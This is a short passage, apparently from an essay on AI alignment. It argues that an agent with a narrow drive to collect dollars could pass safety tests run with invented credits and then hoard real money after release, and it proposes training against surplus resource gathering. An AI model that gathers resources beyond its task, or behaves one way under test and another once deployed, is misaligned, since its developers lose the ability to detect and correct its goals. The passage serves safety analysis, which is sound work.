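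The greatest danger may be that a narrow drive passes safety tests. Developers would have good reason to test an agent with invented credits instead of real money. A dollar collector that couldn't exchange those credits for dollars would gather only what its job required, and its developers might conclude that it had no drive for resources. It would then hoard dollars after release. Testing with dead dollars would catch this agent but miss a money collector, so developers need both tests, along with a final job in which spare money can still be spent but the agent has no further use for it.

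Training against surplus gathering is better than trying to keep the drive narrow, because it can weaken the drive whatever feature it is attached to. This training requires jobs in which the agent could gather each kind of resource but doesn't need to, and a penalty large enough to discourage gathering. The mice that hoarded keys lost very little by making detours, and a short delay might likewise do little to deter an office agent from running one more errand.
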